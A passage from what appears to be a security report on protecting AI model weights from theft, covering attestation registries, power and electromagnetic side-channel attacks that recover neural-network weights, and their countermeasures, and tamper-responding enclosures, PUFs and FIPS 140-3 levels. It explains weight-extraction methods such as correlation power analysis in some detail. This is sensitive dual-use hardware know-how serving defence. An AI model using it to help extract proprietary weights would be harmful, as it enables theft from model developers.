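| *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud company, through a TPM linked to the TEE | About 300–550 ms per check; brings in the TPM's own weaknesses |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance (a registry) | Several independent organisations, jointly | Costly registration, including witnessed visits, and a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for Intel, AMD and Arm processors | Relies on that organisation's physical security |

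TEE Anchor suits the developer's own data centre best, where the organisation that vouches for the servers is also the one whose weights are at risk. A simple list of permitted processors achieves much the same there. On rented machines, TEE Anchor shuts out attackers who use their own servers, provided that the cloud company discloses the processor's identifier, which some prefer not to do. It does not protect against the cloud company or its unsupervised employees, because Sakurai assumes that no attacker can reach the machines of the organisation that vouches for them.

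Second-hand hardware poses a subtler problem, because someone could buy a server, extract its key, and resell the server to a company that then certifies the processor in good faith. The stolen key and the new certificate would carry the same identifier, so forged reports would pass verification. Sakurai leaves defence against supply-chain attacks to the organisation and suggests resetting the machine's attestation data on arrival, where the processor allows it.

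When a server is on a customer's premises, the customer is the likely thief, and a certificate from the customer would prove only that the customer has the machine. The developer could certify the processors it ships, but that would not show whether anyone has since opened the case. The developer would need an enclosure that detects when someone opens it and erases the keys before they can install an interposer.

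## Power and electromagnetic leakage: how much of a model can be recovered

An attacker can sometimes learn what a chip is calculating by measuring the power it draws or the radio waves it gives off, because both vary with the numbers it processes. These unintended signals, called side channels, can reveal an encryption key or a model's weights. Encrypting memory doesn't remove them, because the chip still calculates on unencrypted data.

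Side-channel attacks on encryption date from the 1990s. Researchers applied the same methods to neural networks about twenty years later, but they did not measure how well the methods work on complete, trained models until 2026.

### Why the signals depend on the data

A chip represents each bit as a voltage. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 draws a little charge from the power supply, and changing it back drains that charge, while a bit that keeps its value uses very little power. The current therefore rises with the number of bits that flip in each clock cycle. A changing current also produces a changing electromagnetic field, so an attacker can pick up much the same information with a small antenna.

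To use the signal, the attacker needs a rule that predicts it from the data. One option is the Hamming weight of a number, which is the count of 1s in its binary form. It predicts power well when a chip resets its wires to zero before each transfer, because the number of flips then equals the number of 1s in the new value. The Hamming distance, which is the count of bits in which two numbers differ, suits a register where one value overwrites another. For example, replacing 1 (001 in binary) with 4 (100) flips two bits, although each number contains a single 1.

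Neural networks do most of their arithmetic in a form that suits these rules. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. The processor can't do all of this at once, so it keeps a running sum:

z(i+1) = w(i)·x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

Here x(i) is an input, w(i) is its weight, and z(i) is the sum so far. At each step the new sum typically overwrites the old one in a register, and the number of bits that flip depends on the weight. The attacker predicts the signal from either the Hamming weight of z(i+1) or the Hamming distance between z(i) and z(i+1).

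### Recovering one weight

Correlation power analysis finds a weight by trying every possible value. The attacker runs the device on many known inputs and records a trace for each. For each candidate weight, the attacker calculates the sums it would have produced, predicts the signal, and compares the prediction with the traces using Pearson's correlation coefficient. This coefficient is 1 when two series rise and fall exactly together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It doesn't depend on the scale of the signal or any constant added to it, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit takes.

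Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the inputs are 1, 2, 5 and 7. The products are 3, 6, 15 and 21, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones in binary. If the measurement is perfect, the signal follows these counts exactly.

| Candidate weight | Ones in the sums, starting from 0 | Correlation | Ones in the sums, starting from 1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 1.00 |
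| 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.90 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 | 3, 3, 5, 4 | −0.30 |

When the sum starts from 0, candidate 5 fits almost as well as the correct weight, 3. Candidate 6 fits equally well, because doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left without changing the number of ones. The attacker can tell 3 and 6 apart if earlier inputs have brought the running sum to 1 and the attacker knows this. The correct weight then gives sums of 4, 7, 16 and 22, while 6 gives 7, 13, 31 and 43, and the counts of ones differ.

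Real traces contain far more noise than signal, so an attacker may need thousands or millions of them. The attack is feasible because it recovers one weight at a time. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, while two weights together have up to 4.3 billion combinations. After settling on one weight, the attacker uses it to calculate the next running sum and moves on to the next weight. Once the first layer is complete, its calculated outputs serve as the known inputs of the second. The attacker has to know the network's architecture, and a mistake in one weight can spoil the calculations for those that follow.

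### From microcontrollers to small GPUs

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues were the first to reverse-engineer neural networks this way on real devices, in *CSI Neural Network* (2018). Their attack, known as CSI-NN since it was published at a security conference in 2019, targeted two microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers in appliances and sensors. The networks had only a few neurons in each layer.

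The researchers recovered the architecture as well as the weights. They identified the activation function, which a neuron applies after each weighted sum, by how long it took to compute. On their device, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds on average, while sigmoid took 189 and softmax 814. Multiplications and activation functions also look different in a trace, so the researchers could count the neurons by eye. To find where one layer ended, they tried to recover a neuron's weights under two assumptions about where its inputs came from, and kept the assumption that gave the higher correlation. They recovered weights to within about 0.01, using 1,000 traces in each test.

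The attack can also recover the user's input if the weights are known. The device multiplies each input value by many different weights during a single run, so Batina and colleagues could recover an input from one trace. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, lists both the architecture and the weights as things the attacker must know. Anyone can obtain both if the device runs an openly published model, so the user's data may be at greater risk than when the weights are secret.

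An attacker can sometimes learn about a model's input without knowing the model. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes a classifier trained on electromagnetic traces that identified which handwritten digit a chip was processing about 88% of the time. The classifier only had to choose among ten digits, which is much easier than reconstructing a paragraph of text.

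GPUs are harder targets than microcontrollers because they do so many calculations at once. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a reprogrammable chip by varying the number of units that multiplied the same input by different weights. About 15 units were enough to hide each weight in the chip's total power draw in a noise-free simulation, and eight were enough on the real chip. Recording more traces doesn't help the attacker, because the units share an input and their power draws are related. If the units process unrelated inputs, the power draw of the rest of the chip is more like random noise, which an attacker can average out.

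Brosch and colleagues studied only the chip's total power draw and overall electromagnetic field. They still consider a probe placed very close to one unit a threat, because it picks up less activity from the rest of the chip.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used an electromagnetic probe to extract weights from the GPUs of the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, small computers that NVIDIA sells for robots and cameras. Both ran a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network with millions of weights.

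On the Jetson Nano, researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces that took ten days to record. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from the first layer with up to 3 million traces. They couldn't recover weights from later layers of the Orin Nano because each result there combines four 8-bit weights, so they would have had to test more than four billion combinations instead of 256.

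Once the traces were recorded and aligned, analysing them took about six minutes for each 16-bit weight. At that rate, analysing a million weights one after another would take about 11 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many computers. Horvath and colleagues judged that a full extraction was beyond their own resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or a state. They expected the method to work on data-centre GPUs with more probes and at higher cost, but didn't test this. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

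BarraCUDA's weights were random numbers instead of the product of training, a choice that turned out to matter.

### Kraken: a Jetson board and a graphics card behind glass

Most AI work on a modern GPU runs on tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. BarraCUDA attacked only the GPU's general-purpose circuits. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) extended the attack to tensor cores, first with a probe close to the chip and then with an antenna further away.

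For the close-range attack, they turned the GPU's parallelism to their advantage. One instruction multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs. Earlier work had predicted the power draw of a single calculation and treated the others as noise, whereas Horvath and colleagues predicted the total:

predicted signal = HD(old sum 1, new sum 1) + … + HD(old sum 16, new sum 16)

The researchers also combined signals from different moments, because the network reuses each weight many times while processing an input. Predicting the total brought the average to between 100,000 and 300,000 traces per weight (the paper gives both figures). Combining three moments brought it down to about 10,000 in their best example.

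The attack targeted a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights of the first layer but none of the second. The attacker had to choose the inputs, setting three out of every four to zero so that each result depended on one unknown weight. This is possible for the first layer of an image network, which receives the image directly. Users of a language model can't set individual inputs to zero, because the model first converts each token to a fixed list of numbers.

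The long-range experiment used an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, to run Llama 3.2 1B, an openly published language model with about a billion weights. The antenna was at most 100 cm from the chip, with glass between them at that distance.

| Information | What the long-range experiment found |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens generated | Clearly visible, because the model runs once for each token |
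| Batch size (prompts processed together) | Larger batches take visibly longer, though not in proportion |
| User input | A statistical test could tell fixed inputs from random ones; no text was reconstructed |
| Weights, at 100 cm through glass | One weight in each of three matrices, with the seven weights before it assumed known |
| Architecture | Assumed known |

The three matrices belong to the model's first layer. For each, the researchers used 2 million traces to test 5,106 candidates for the eighth weight. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. An attacker who did not know the other seven weights would have to test up to about 18 trillion combinations for each weight, and would need to hold part of the calculation constant, which is difficult with a language model. Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting the long-range signal is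 not yet practical.

The test conditions also favoured the attacker. In the leakage tests, each batch repeated one prompt 32 or 128 times, so the signals from the calculations reinforced one another. A commercial service mixes prompts from many users, and an eavesdropper wouldn't know most of them. The most usable result is the token count, which shows how long an answer is and when the machine is busy.

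### Why a whole model is much harder

One objection to these attacks is that they stop after a layer or two. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) investigates what happens when an attacker tries to go further. Three members of the team had also worked on BarraCUDA and Kraken.

The study gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. It calculated what a perfect measurement would contain instead of measuring a device, so the attacker saw exact bit counts without noise. The study also ran the same kind of attack on the AES cipher for comparison.

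| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Treated as one | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 for the full key |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 for a copy of equal accuracy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 for a copy of equal accuracy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | 200,000 were not enough |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are older image-recognition networks of similar size, so the difference between them comes mainly from depth. The number of traces needed grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers. In VGG-11, the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is much deeper, with 96 layers.

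#### Rounding

A wrong guess at a neural network's weight is harder to reject than a wrong guess at a cipher key. Because a cipher scrambles its data, a key guess that is wrong by one bit produces a completely different result, whereas a slightly wrong weight produces only a slightly wrong sum, and rounding can remove the difference altogether.

The networks in the study used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only about three significant decimal digits. The next number this format can represent after 8 is about 8.0078. If the running sum is 8 and two candidate weights would add 0.0100 and 0.0101, both new sums round to 8.0078, so both candidates give the same predicted signal. This happens more often as the sum grows. About half the inputs separated the correct weight from its nearest neighbour for the second weight in a group, but almost none did for the last weights in a long group.

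#### Falling variety

Correlation power analysis depends on varied data, because a weight that is always multiplied by the same input always produces the same signal. A cipher's data stays varied at every step, but an image-recognition network gradually discards information it doesn't need to identify the object, so values deep in the network become more alike, and many are zero.

Random weights are a poor stand-in for trained ones when testing weight-recovery attacks. When Qaiss and colleagues filled their small network with random weights drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, as BarraCUDA had done, the values computed by the network grew until they overflowed the 16-bit format in the fourth layer. With a popular training library's standard starting weights, those values shrank towards zero. In both cases the attack recovered no weights correctly from the fourth or fifth layer on. It got much further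 with a trained network, especially when the inputs were real photographs instead of random pixels.

For larger networks, the attacker also had to choose which position in the image to analyze. An image network applies the same weights at many positions, and the data varies more at some than at others. Extraction of VGG-11 failed with a fixed position, even with 40,000 traces, but succeeded when the attacker chose the position with the most varied data for each weight.

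#### Noise

Qaiss and colleagues then added noise. To find a realistic level, they simulated the BarraCUDA experiment and raised the noise until their results matched. The noise had a standard deviation of about 850 on a scale where each bit counts as 1, so a 16-bit sum can contribute at most 16.

A repeat of the attack at that level on a trained EfficientNet, using 12.24 million traces, recovered 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer exactly, and 1.74% of those in the second. The earlier simulation's match with BarraCUDA had depended on attacking each weight using the true values of all the weights before it, which a real thief wouldn't have.

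These results don't set a lower limit on what an attacker needs. The simulated attacker used one moment per weight, but *Kraken* showed that combining several can cut the number of traces considerably. The noise level came from the equipment used in *BarraCUDA*, and a better probe would reduce it. The study also covered only floating-point arithmetic. Operators often convert weights to 8-bit or 4-bit integers to save memory, and Qaiss and colleagues say that integer models may be easier to attack. The conversion can also reveal a little information by itself. According to *Kraken*, the usual method scales each block of weights by its largest value, so an attacker who knows the scheme already knows something about one weight in every block.

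Still, the attack is far from recovering a whole model. It failed at the first layer of a small network under realistic noise, and at 21 layers without any noise. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that better equipment and more traces are unlikely to make an attack on a whole model practical, and that doing so would require a new technique.

### Why an approximate copy is cheaper

A stolen model can be useful even if many of its weights are slightly wrong, whereas a thief who wants a cipher key needs every bit of it. Qaiss and colleagues couldn't recover every weight of their eight-layer network exactly, even with 150,000 noise-free traces. With 5,000, their copy was about as accurate as the original, which classified 84% of its test images correctly.

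The rounding that prevents an attacker from recovering the exact weight also limits the effect of the attacker's error on the copied network. If two candidate weights give the same rounded sum, it hardly matters which one the copy contains. ReLU removes other errors by turning every negative number into zero, whether or not the number was correct. When the researchers introduced a tiny error into one weight, more than 80% of the running sums returned to their correct values within a few steps.

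One error that does matter is reversing the signs of all of a neuron's weights. If the neuron's inputs are all zero or positive, this changes the bit counts by a nearly constant amount, which barely affects the correlation. In the last layer, the error makes the copy consistently get one category wrong. The thief can find that category with a few labelled images and flip the signs back.

An approximate copy also helps an attacker fool the original. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to make mistakes, are easiest to construct with access to the weights. Examples made with the 5,000-trace copy worked about as well as those made with an exact copy. Even a thief who extracts only the first few layers can train the rest with less data.

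Exact recovery of a weight is possible on simple hardware. In *Guess My Weight* (October 2026), Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered all 32 bits of one weight from a 67-weight network on a small microcontroller. The target was the network's first weight, which the device multiplied by an input the attacker chose. They first recorded 50,000 power traces on the same board with known weights, to learn how its power draw related to its data. They then recovered the secret weight in 99% of trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more.

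The hardest wrong answers to eliminate were the correct weight divided by 2, 4, 16 and 256, for the same reason that 6 tied with 3 in the example above. The experiment doesn't show whether the learned model would transfer to a second board, as a thief would need it to, and it doesn't cover deeper layers.

### Fine-tuned models and encryption keys

A thief doesn't always need to steal all the weights. Many companies adapt a published model to their own purposes, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, two 4,096 by 8 matrices contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. The thief can download the rest of the model, which is public.

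Horvath and colleagues make this argument in *Kraken* and consider the long search for each weight acceptable when so few are secret. However, they tested the idea only on Llama's published weights and did not extract any LoRA weights. The saving may also be smaller if the developer has merged the LoRA weights into the original matrices. The thief would then have to measure small changes to known weights, and an approximate copy could miss them and end up close to the published model.

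An attacker can get a complete model more directly by stealing the key that decrypts the weights file, and side-channel attacks were designed to recover keys. The attacker can guess a 16-byte AES key one byte at a time, testing 16 × 256 = 4,096 possibilities in total. The recovered key decrypts the whole file, giving an exact copy of every layer, however deep.

Loading a large model also gives an attacker many operations to measure. Decrypting a terabyte of weights in 16-byte blocks takes more than 60 billion AES operations, all of which depend on the same key if one key covers the whole file. Developers can limit this by encrypting the file in pieces, each with its own key. The risk also depends on which circuit does the decryption. Fast encryption circuits process many blocks at once, which adds noise to the attacker's measurements, and chip designers have had decades to develop protections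 for keys. Few AI accelerators are likely to have comparable protection for their multiplication circuits.

### Who is in a position to listen

In the developer's own data centre, an eavesdropper would have to get equipment close to the servers, which sit in metal cases among many others doing similar work. One antenna would also pick up mixed signals from all the accelerators running a large model together. The published evidence suggests that the eavesdropper could learn how busy the machines are, but not the weights. Shielded rooms, which a later section covers, are mainly a precaution against states with better methods than the published ones.

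On rented machines, a technician at the cloud company could get much closer, and could also sign up as a customer of the model to send it known prompts. Some measurements don't require physical access. Qaiss and colleagues note that researchers have worked out network architectures from the power readings a computer makes available to software, although these readings are probably too coarse to reveal weights. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks one source of such readings, the GPU's performance counters.

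A customer who hosts the hardware has everything these experiments require, including the choice of inputs and the option of buying an identical machine to practise on. A side-channel attack on the weights is a realistic long-term threat to a small image network in a camera or drone, but a customer hosting a large language model would probably do better to target the keys.

### Countermeasures and their costs

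Designers can either weaken the signal or remove its dependence on the secret. The overheads below come from the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues, which gives the direction of each change but not exact figures.

| Countermeasure | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Combines secret values with random numbers | Slower, moderately more power |
| Shuffling | Runs calculations in random order | Slower, more power |
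| Balanced circuits | Flip the same number of bits in every operation | Larger and slower chip |
| Added noise | Drowns the signal in irrelevant activity | More power |
| Shielding and filtering | Block radio waves and smooth the power supply | Money and space, with almost no loss of speed |

Masking gives the strongest guarantee. The chip splits each weight into two random parts that add up to it, and multiplies the input by each part separately. For example, with 8-bit numbers that wrap round at 256, a weight of 3 could become 200 and 59, since 200 + 59 = 259, which wraps round to 3. If the input is 5, the two products are 232 and 39 after wrapping, and their sum wraps round to 15, the correct answer. The chip picks new parts for every run, so an attacker can't learn anything about the weight from either product by itself.

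Masking, which splits each value into random parts that add up to it, at least doubles the multiplications. Functions like ReLU need extra steps because they can't be applied to each part separately. According to Brosch and colleagues, masking also requires large quantities of random numbers and major changes to the hardware. Floating-point arithmetic makes masking harder still, because rounding would prevent the parts from adding up exactly. An attacker can still attack a masked chip by combining signals from the moments when it handles each part. Kraken's method of combining moments comes from attacks of this kind on ciphers, but Horvath and colleagues used it to attack an unprotected network with fewer traces. Brosch and colleagues knew of no attack that combined signals in this way against a masked neural network.

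Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip performs the multiplications in a different random order each time, so the attacker cannot tell which weight caused which part of the trace. Brosch and colleagues report that the number of traces needed grows with the square of the number of possible positions. Spreading a calculation over 32 positions would therefore require about a thousand times as many traces. *BlackJack* (2023) tested a hardware design for shuffling against a reproduction of the CSI-NN attack. The original attack, without shuffling, had produced copies that lost less than 1% of their accuracy, but copies made from the shuffled device were much less accurate. Shuffling requires calculations that can be done at different times, so it suits small chips better than those that process a whole layer at once.

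BarraCUDA suggests a defence with less overhead for some networks. Many neurons add a secret constant, called a bias, at the end of the running sum. If the processor starts from the bias instead of zero, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together. With 16-bit numbers, that raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to more than four billion. The defence doesn't help when the weights are 8-bit integers, because the bias is then usually in a different format that can't be loaded into the same register.

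Adding noise makes every attack take longer but rules none out, since an attacker can record more traces and average them. In the noisy simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, doubling a small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed from about 200,000 to 400,000, and after another doubling 800,000 were not enough. Generating the noise uses extra power for as long as the chip is running, while an attacker has to collect the traces only once.

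According to Horvath and colleagues, metal shielding alone would stop the long-range attack. It does little against someone who owns the device and can remove the shield. Shielding also leaves the power cable exposed unless the designer adds a filter, and a customer who opens the case can measure the current on the device side of the filter.

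## Enclosures that show or respond to tampering

Encrypted memory, attestation and radio shielding protect much less once an intruder opens the server's case. The intruder can then fit an interposer to the memory bus or place a probe beside the chip, and the remote owner of the weights cannot tell. A security enclosure is meant to slow intruders, show visible damage, or destroy the secrets inside before anyone reaches them.

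### One technician, one hour

A technician alone with an ordinary running server can install an interposer in a few minutes, and the case looks the same once closed.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a survey of chip features that could help enforce rules on AI, defines a tamper-resistant case as one that raises the cost of tampering beyond some attackers' budgets. For example, a technician trying to reach a circuit board set in hard resin may run out of time. But resistance alone doesn't alert the owner, so the technician may be able to try again another night.

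A tamper-evident case lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has been inside, but it doesn't stop a technician from getting in. If the inspector comes once a week, the technician may have up to a week to extract the weights, and the owner can't take back a stolen copy.

A tamper-responding case detects when it is opened and acts immediately, usually by erasing the encryption keys. A technician who opens it can then read only ciphertext, and the server stays out of service until someone inspects it and loads new keys.

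The survey reserves "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat. Vendors use the word more loosely.

### Seals and cameras

The simplest way to reveal tampering is to put a numbered seal across a server's lid and point a camera at the rack. Inspectors already use both to monitor nuclear materials, and most data centres have cameras. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adapting such methods to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years. They note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but think it would be hard to do this undetected on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators.

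That argument suits their purpose better than it suits the protection of weights. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a sealed monitoring processor beside each AI chip so that companies or states could prove how they use their chips. A state cheating on a treaty would probably have to tamper with thousands of chips, but a thief who wants a model may need to open only one server, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge.

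For weights, a seal works mainly as a deterrent. It may deter an employee of the developer or the cloud company, who could lose their job or go to prison, but it is much less useful against a customer who plans to keep the weights and controls when inspectors can visit.

### Detecting an intrusion

A tamper-responding enclosure needs sensors that cover its whole surface. A common method is to embed a fine conductor in the wall, folded back and forth so that any hole large enough to be useful to an attacker would cross it. A circuit inside measures the conductor's resistance, which changes if a drill cuts the conductor. Other designs measure capacitance, the amount of charge that neighbouring conductors hold at a given voltage, which changes when something damages or moves them.

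A radio transmitter inside the case can be used to monitor the whole interior. A receiver records the pattern of reflected waves, which changes if someone inserts a tool. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype they cite had been tested only with metal probes.

Designers add sensors for attacks that might leave the wall intact. Temperature sensors can detect an attempt to chill the memory, and sensors on the supply voltage can detect an attempt to disturb the processor. Petrie and Aarne also list sensors for lasers and radiation. They suggest letting many sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one.

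All of this needs electricity, even when the server is in a lorry or a warehouse. The 2025 survey suggests several layers of batteries. If someone removes a large battery outside the protected area, a smaller one inside keeps the sensors running and triggers the response after a delay long enough to allow ordinary maintenance. A capacitor can store enough energy for a final response when the batteries run low.

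### Erasing keys and disabling chips

Erasing keys is the standard response to tampering because keys are small and a circuit can overwrite them almost instantly. The stored weights are unreadable without them. If the attestation key is also erased, the machine can no longer sign reports, so a remote owner will refuse to send it anything. Petrie and Aarne also suggest having each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that the owner can investigate any that stop sending it.

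A running server also holds plaintext weights in HBM, and erasing keys doesn't remove them. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM and can move about 3,000 GB a second, so it could in principle overwrite all of it in about 27 milliseconds. That works only if the chip still has power and can carry out the command. If the tamper response cuts the power instead, the enclosure has to keep the intruder out until the data in memory decays.

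The flexHEG design has an optional further step, which is to disable the AI chip permanently. Its purpose is to stop the owner of a chip from removing the monitoring processor and carrying on. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods:

- Capacitors charged during normal operation discharge into the chip and burn out its circuits. This could be added to existing boards.
- Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently, change settings that the chip needs in order to work. The chip's designer has to build them in.
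- Nanothermite, a reactive powder on the chip's surface, burns through it when an electrical pulse ignites it.

A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas proposed fitting a commercially made detonator into a standard GPU heatsink. The speakers preferred it to nanothermite because it was cheaper, needed no custom manufacturing, and had proved reliable in hot environments. They reported experiments supporting the idea.

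Destroying the chip adds little protection for weights that have already been erased, and it makes false alarms much more expensive. If a company has 100,000 enclosures and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per year, it will have about 100 false alarms a year. Staff can inspect those servers and load new keys if the response only erases keys, but the company has to replace the chips if the response destroys them.

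An attacker could also trigger a destructive tamper response deliberately, as sabotage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes keeping the tamper circuit separate from the monitoring processor, which can receive updates, so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely.

### Keys made from the enclosure itself

A conventional enclosure needs battery power from the day it leaves a trusted factory, and batteries run out. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this problem by deriving a key from the enclosure's own physical properties. Small random differences from manufacturing make each enclosure unique, and nobody can reproduce them on purpose.

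*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) analyses a foil that wraps around a whole circuit board.

1. The foil contains two layers of electrodes between two shielding layers. Wherever electrodes from the two layers couple, they have a slightly different capacitance.
2. When the device starts, a circuit inside the foil measures these capacitances and rounds each one to a few bits.
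3. An error-correcting code removes small changes caused by noise, ageing, temperature and humidity. It relies on correction data recorded when the device was made.
4. The corrected bits yield a key, which unlocks the device's other keys.

Drilling through the foil while the device is off changes enough of the capacitances that the circuit derives the wrong key, so the device can't decrypt its secrets. The attacker can't extract the correct key from storage either, because the device doesn't store it. Once the device has started, the same sensors can monitor for intrusions and erase the key if they detect one.

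The error correction must fix changes caused by ordinary wear but not those caused by drilling. Designers aim for a failure rate below one in a million starts, or sometimes one in a billion. At one in a million, a company that restarted 100,000 servers every month would lose access to about one server a year.

An attacker who drills a hole may be able to measure the surviving capacitances and guess the rest. Maringer and Hiller calculated how many capacitances a foil needs to make guessing as hard as breaking a 128-bit key. In one practical scenario, with each value rounded to 3 bits, the minimum was 459 capacitances, or 1,377 raw bits. The bits beyond 128 compensate for errors and for whatever the attacker can still read. They also found that one existing design had too few capacitances, so either its error-correction data leaks information about the key or the design is insecure in some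 other way.

The foil may also help against side channels. Maringer and Hiller consider power analysis infeasible because the attacker can measure only the whole board's power supply, not an individual chip's.

#### The moment the key is read

A PUF's key doesn't exist while the device is off, but the device has to recreate it at every start. Petrie and Aarne point out that the key then travels along wires and sits in registers. An attacker could read it there with microscopic needles, or with a laser that detects voltages inside the chip.

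Some PUFs can produce many different keys, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a device needs the same key every time it decrypts data encrypted under that key. Petrie and Aarne prefer to lay out the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires and registers without first destroying the PUF.

Deriving the key may also take seconds, while some attacks need a response within milliseconds, so a running device still needs active sensors.

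Petrie and Aarne raise another objection, which applies mainly to their own goal of disabling the chip. Destroying the PUF key disables a chip only if it makes something essential unreadable, such as the firmware. But many chips share the same firmware, so one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy that works on all of them. This matters less to a model's owner, because losing the key makes the encrypted weights unreadable whether or not the chip still works.

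### The FIPS 140-3 levels

Hardware security modules, small devices that hold cryptographic keys, have used tamper-responding enclosures for decades. Independent laboratories test each product against FIPS 140-3, a US standard set out in NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), and the US and Canadian governments jointly validate the results. The standard's four levels are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for device makers, summarises the physical requirements.

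| Level | Physical protection | The technician with an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | Opens the device unnoticed |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the internal workings | Gets in but leaves a trace |
| 3 | A strong case that erases unprotected keys if someone opens a cover or door, and openings that resist probing | Loses the keys by opening the lid, but might drill through a wall |
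| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, plus protection against deliberately induced faults | Loses the keys by drilling too |

At Level 3, the maker must also show that abnormal operating conditions don't compromise the device, either by testing it or by building in protection. At Level 4, the maker must build in the protection.

Few products reach Level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, all made by IBM or Private Machines. IBM's is a PCIe card (NIST, *Certificate #4558*). The ENFORCER R1 from Private Machines is a stand-alone box that erases its keys as soon as someone tampers with it (NIST, *Certificate #3932*).

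Both certificates were issued under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to historical status on 21 September 2026, according to *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, an announcement from Utimaco, which makes such modules. NIST says agencies should not base purchases on the historical list. The change was administrative and does not reflect a newly discovered weakness. A successor, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

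NIST warns that a module can meet the standard and still be insecure. The standard covers sensitive but unclassified information, and its stated aim is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it.

### Why AI accelerators have nothing comparable

#### Heat

NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, while a PCIe slot, which holds IBM's card, supplies at most 75 watts. Most research on tamper protection concerns even smaller devices, such as smart cards and microcontrollers.

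An enclosure without openings would trap the chip's heat. A protective wall between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the wall goes around the cooler as well, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing air through metallised foam, which blocks any straight path for a tool and whose exact shape a radio sensor could check. With liquid cooling, a closed loop could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so the coolant inside would never cross the wall.

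#### Fast links

Data that leaves the enclosure must be encrypted, or a thief can read it by tapping the cable. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an H100's computing capacity this encryption would use. The chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations on 8-bit numbers a second. The cipher, AES-256, takes 14 rounds of about four operations for each byte, which they round to 50 operations. Authentication adds about half as many again, for a total of 75 operations per byte.

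share of capacity = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

The paper mistakenly prints the HBM bandwidth in the PCIe line, which would give 11% again. The reported 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s, the PCIe speed the paper gives elsewhere.

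These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits could do better. But the HBM figure probably leaves out a large overhead, because it doesn't include the counters and tags needed to resist replay.

Chipmakers have already accepted the overhead of encrypting the links. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so links are a smaller obstacle to a secure enclosure than when Petrie and Aarne wrote.

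#### Repair

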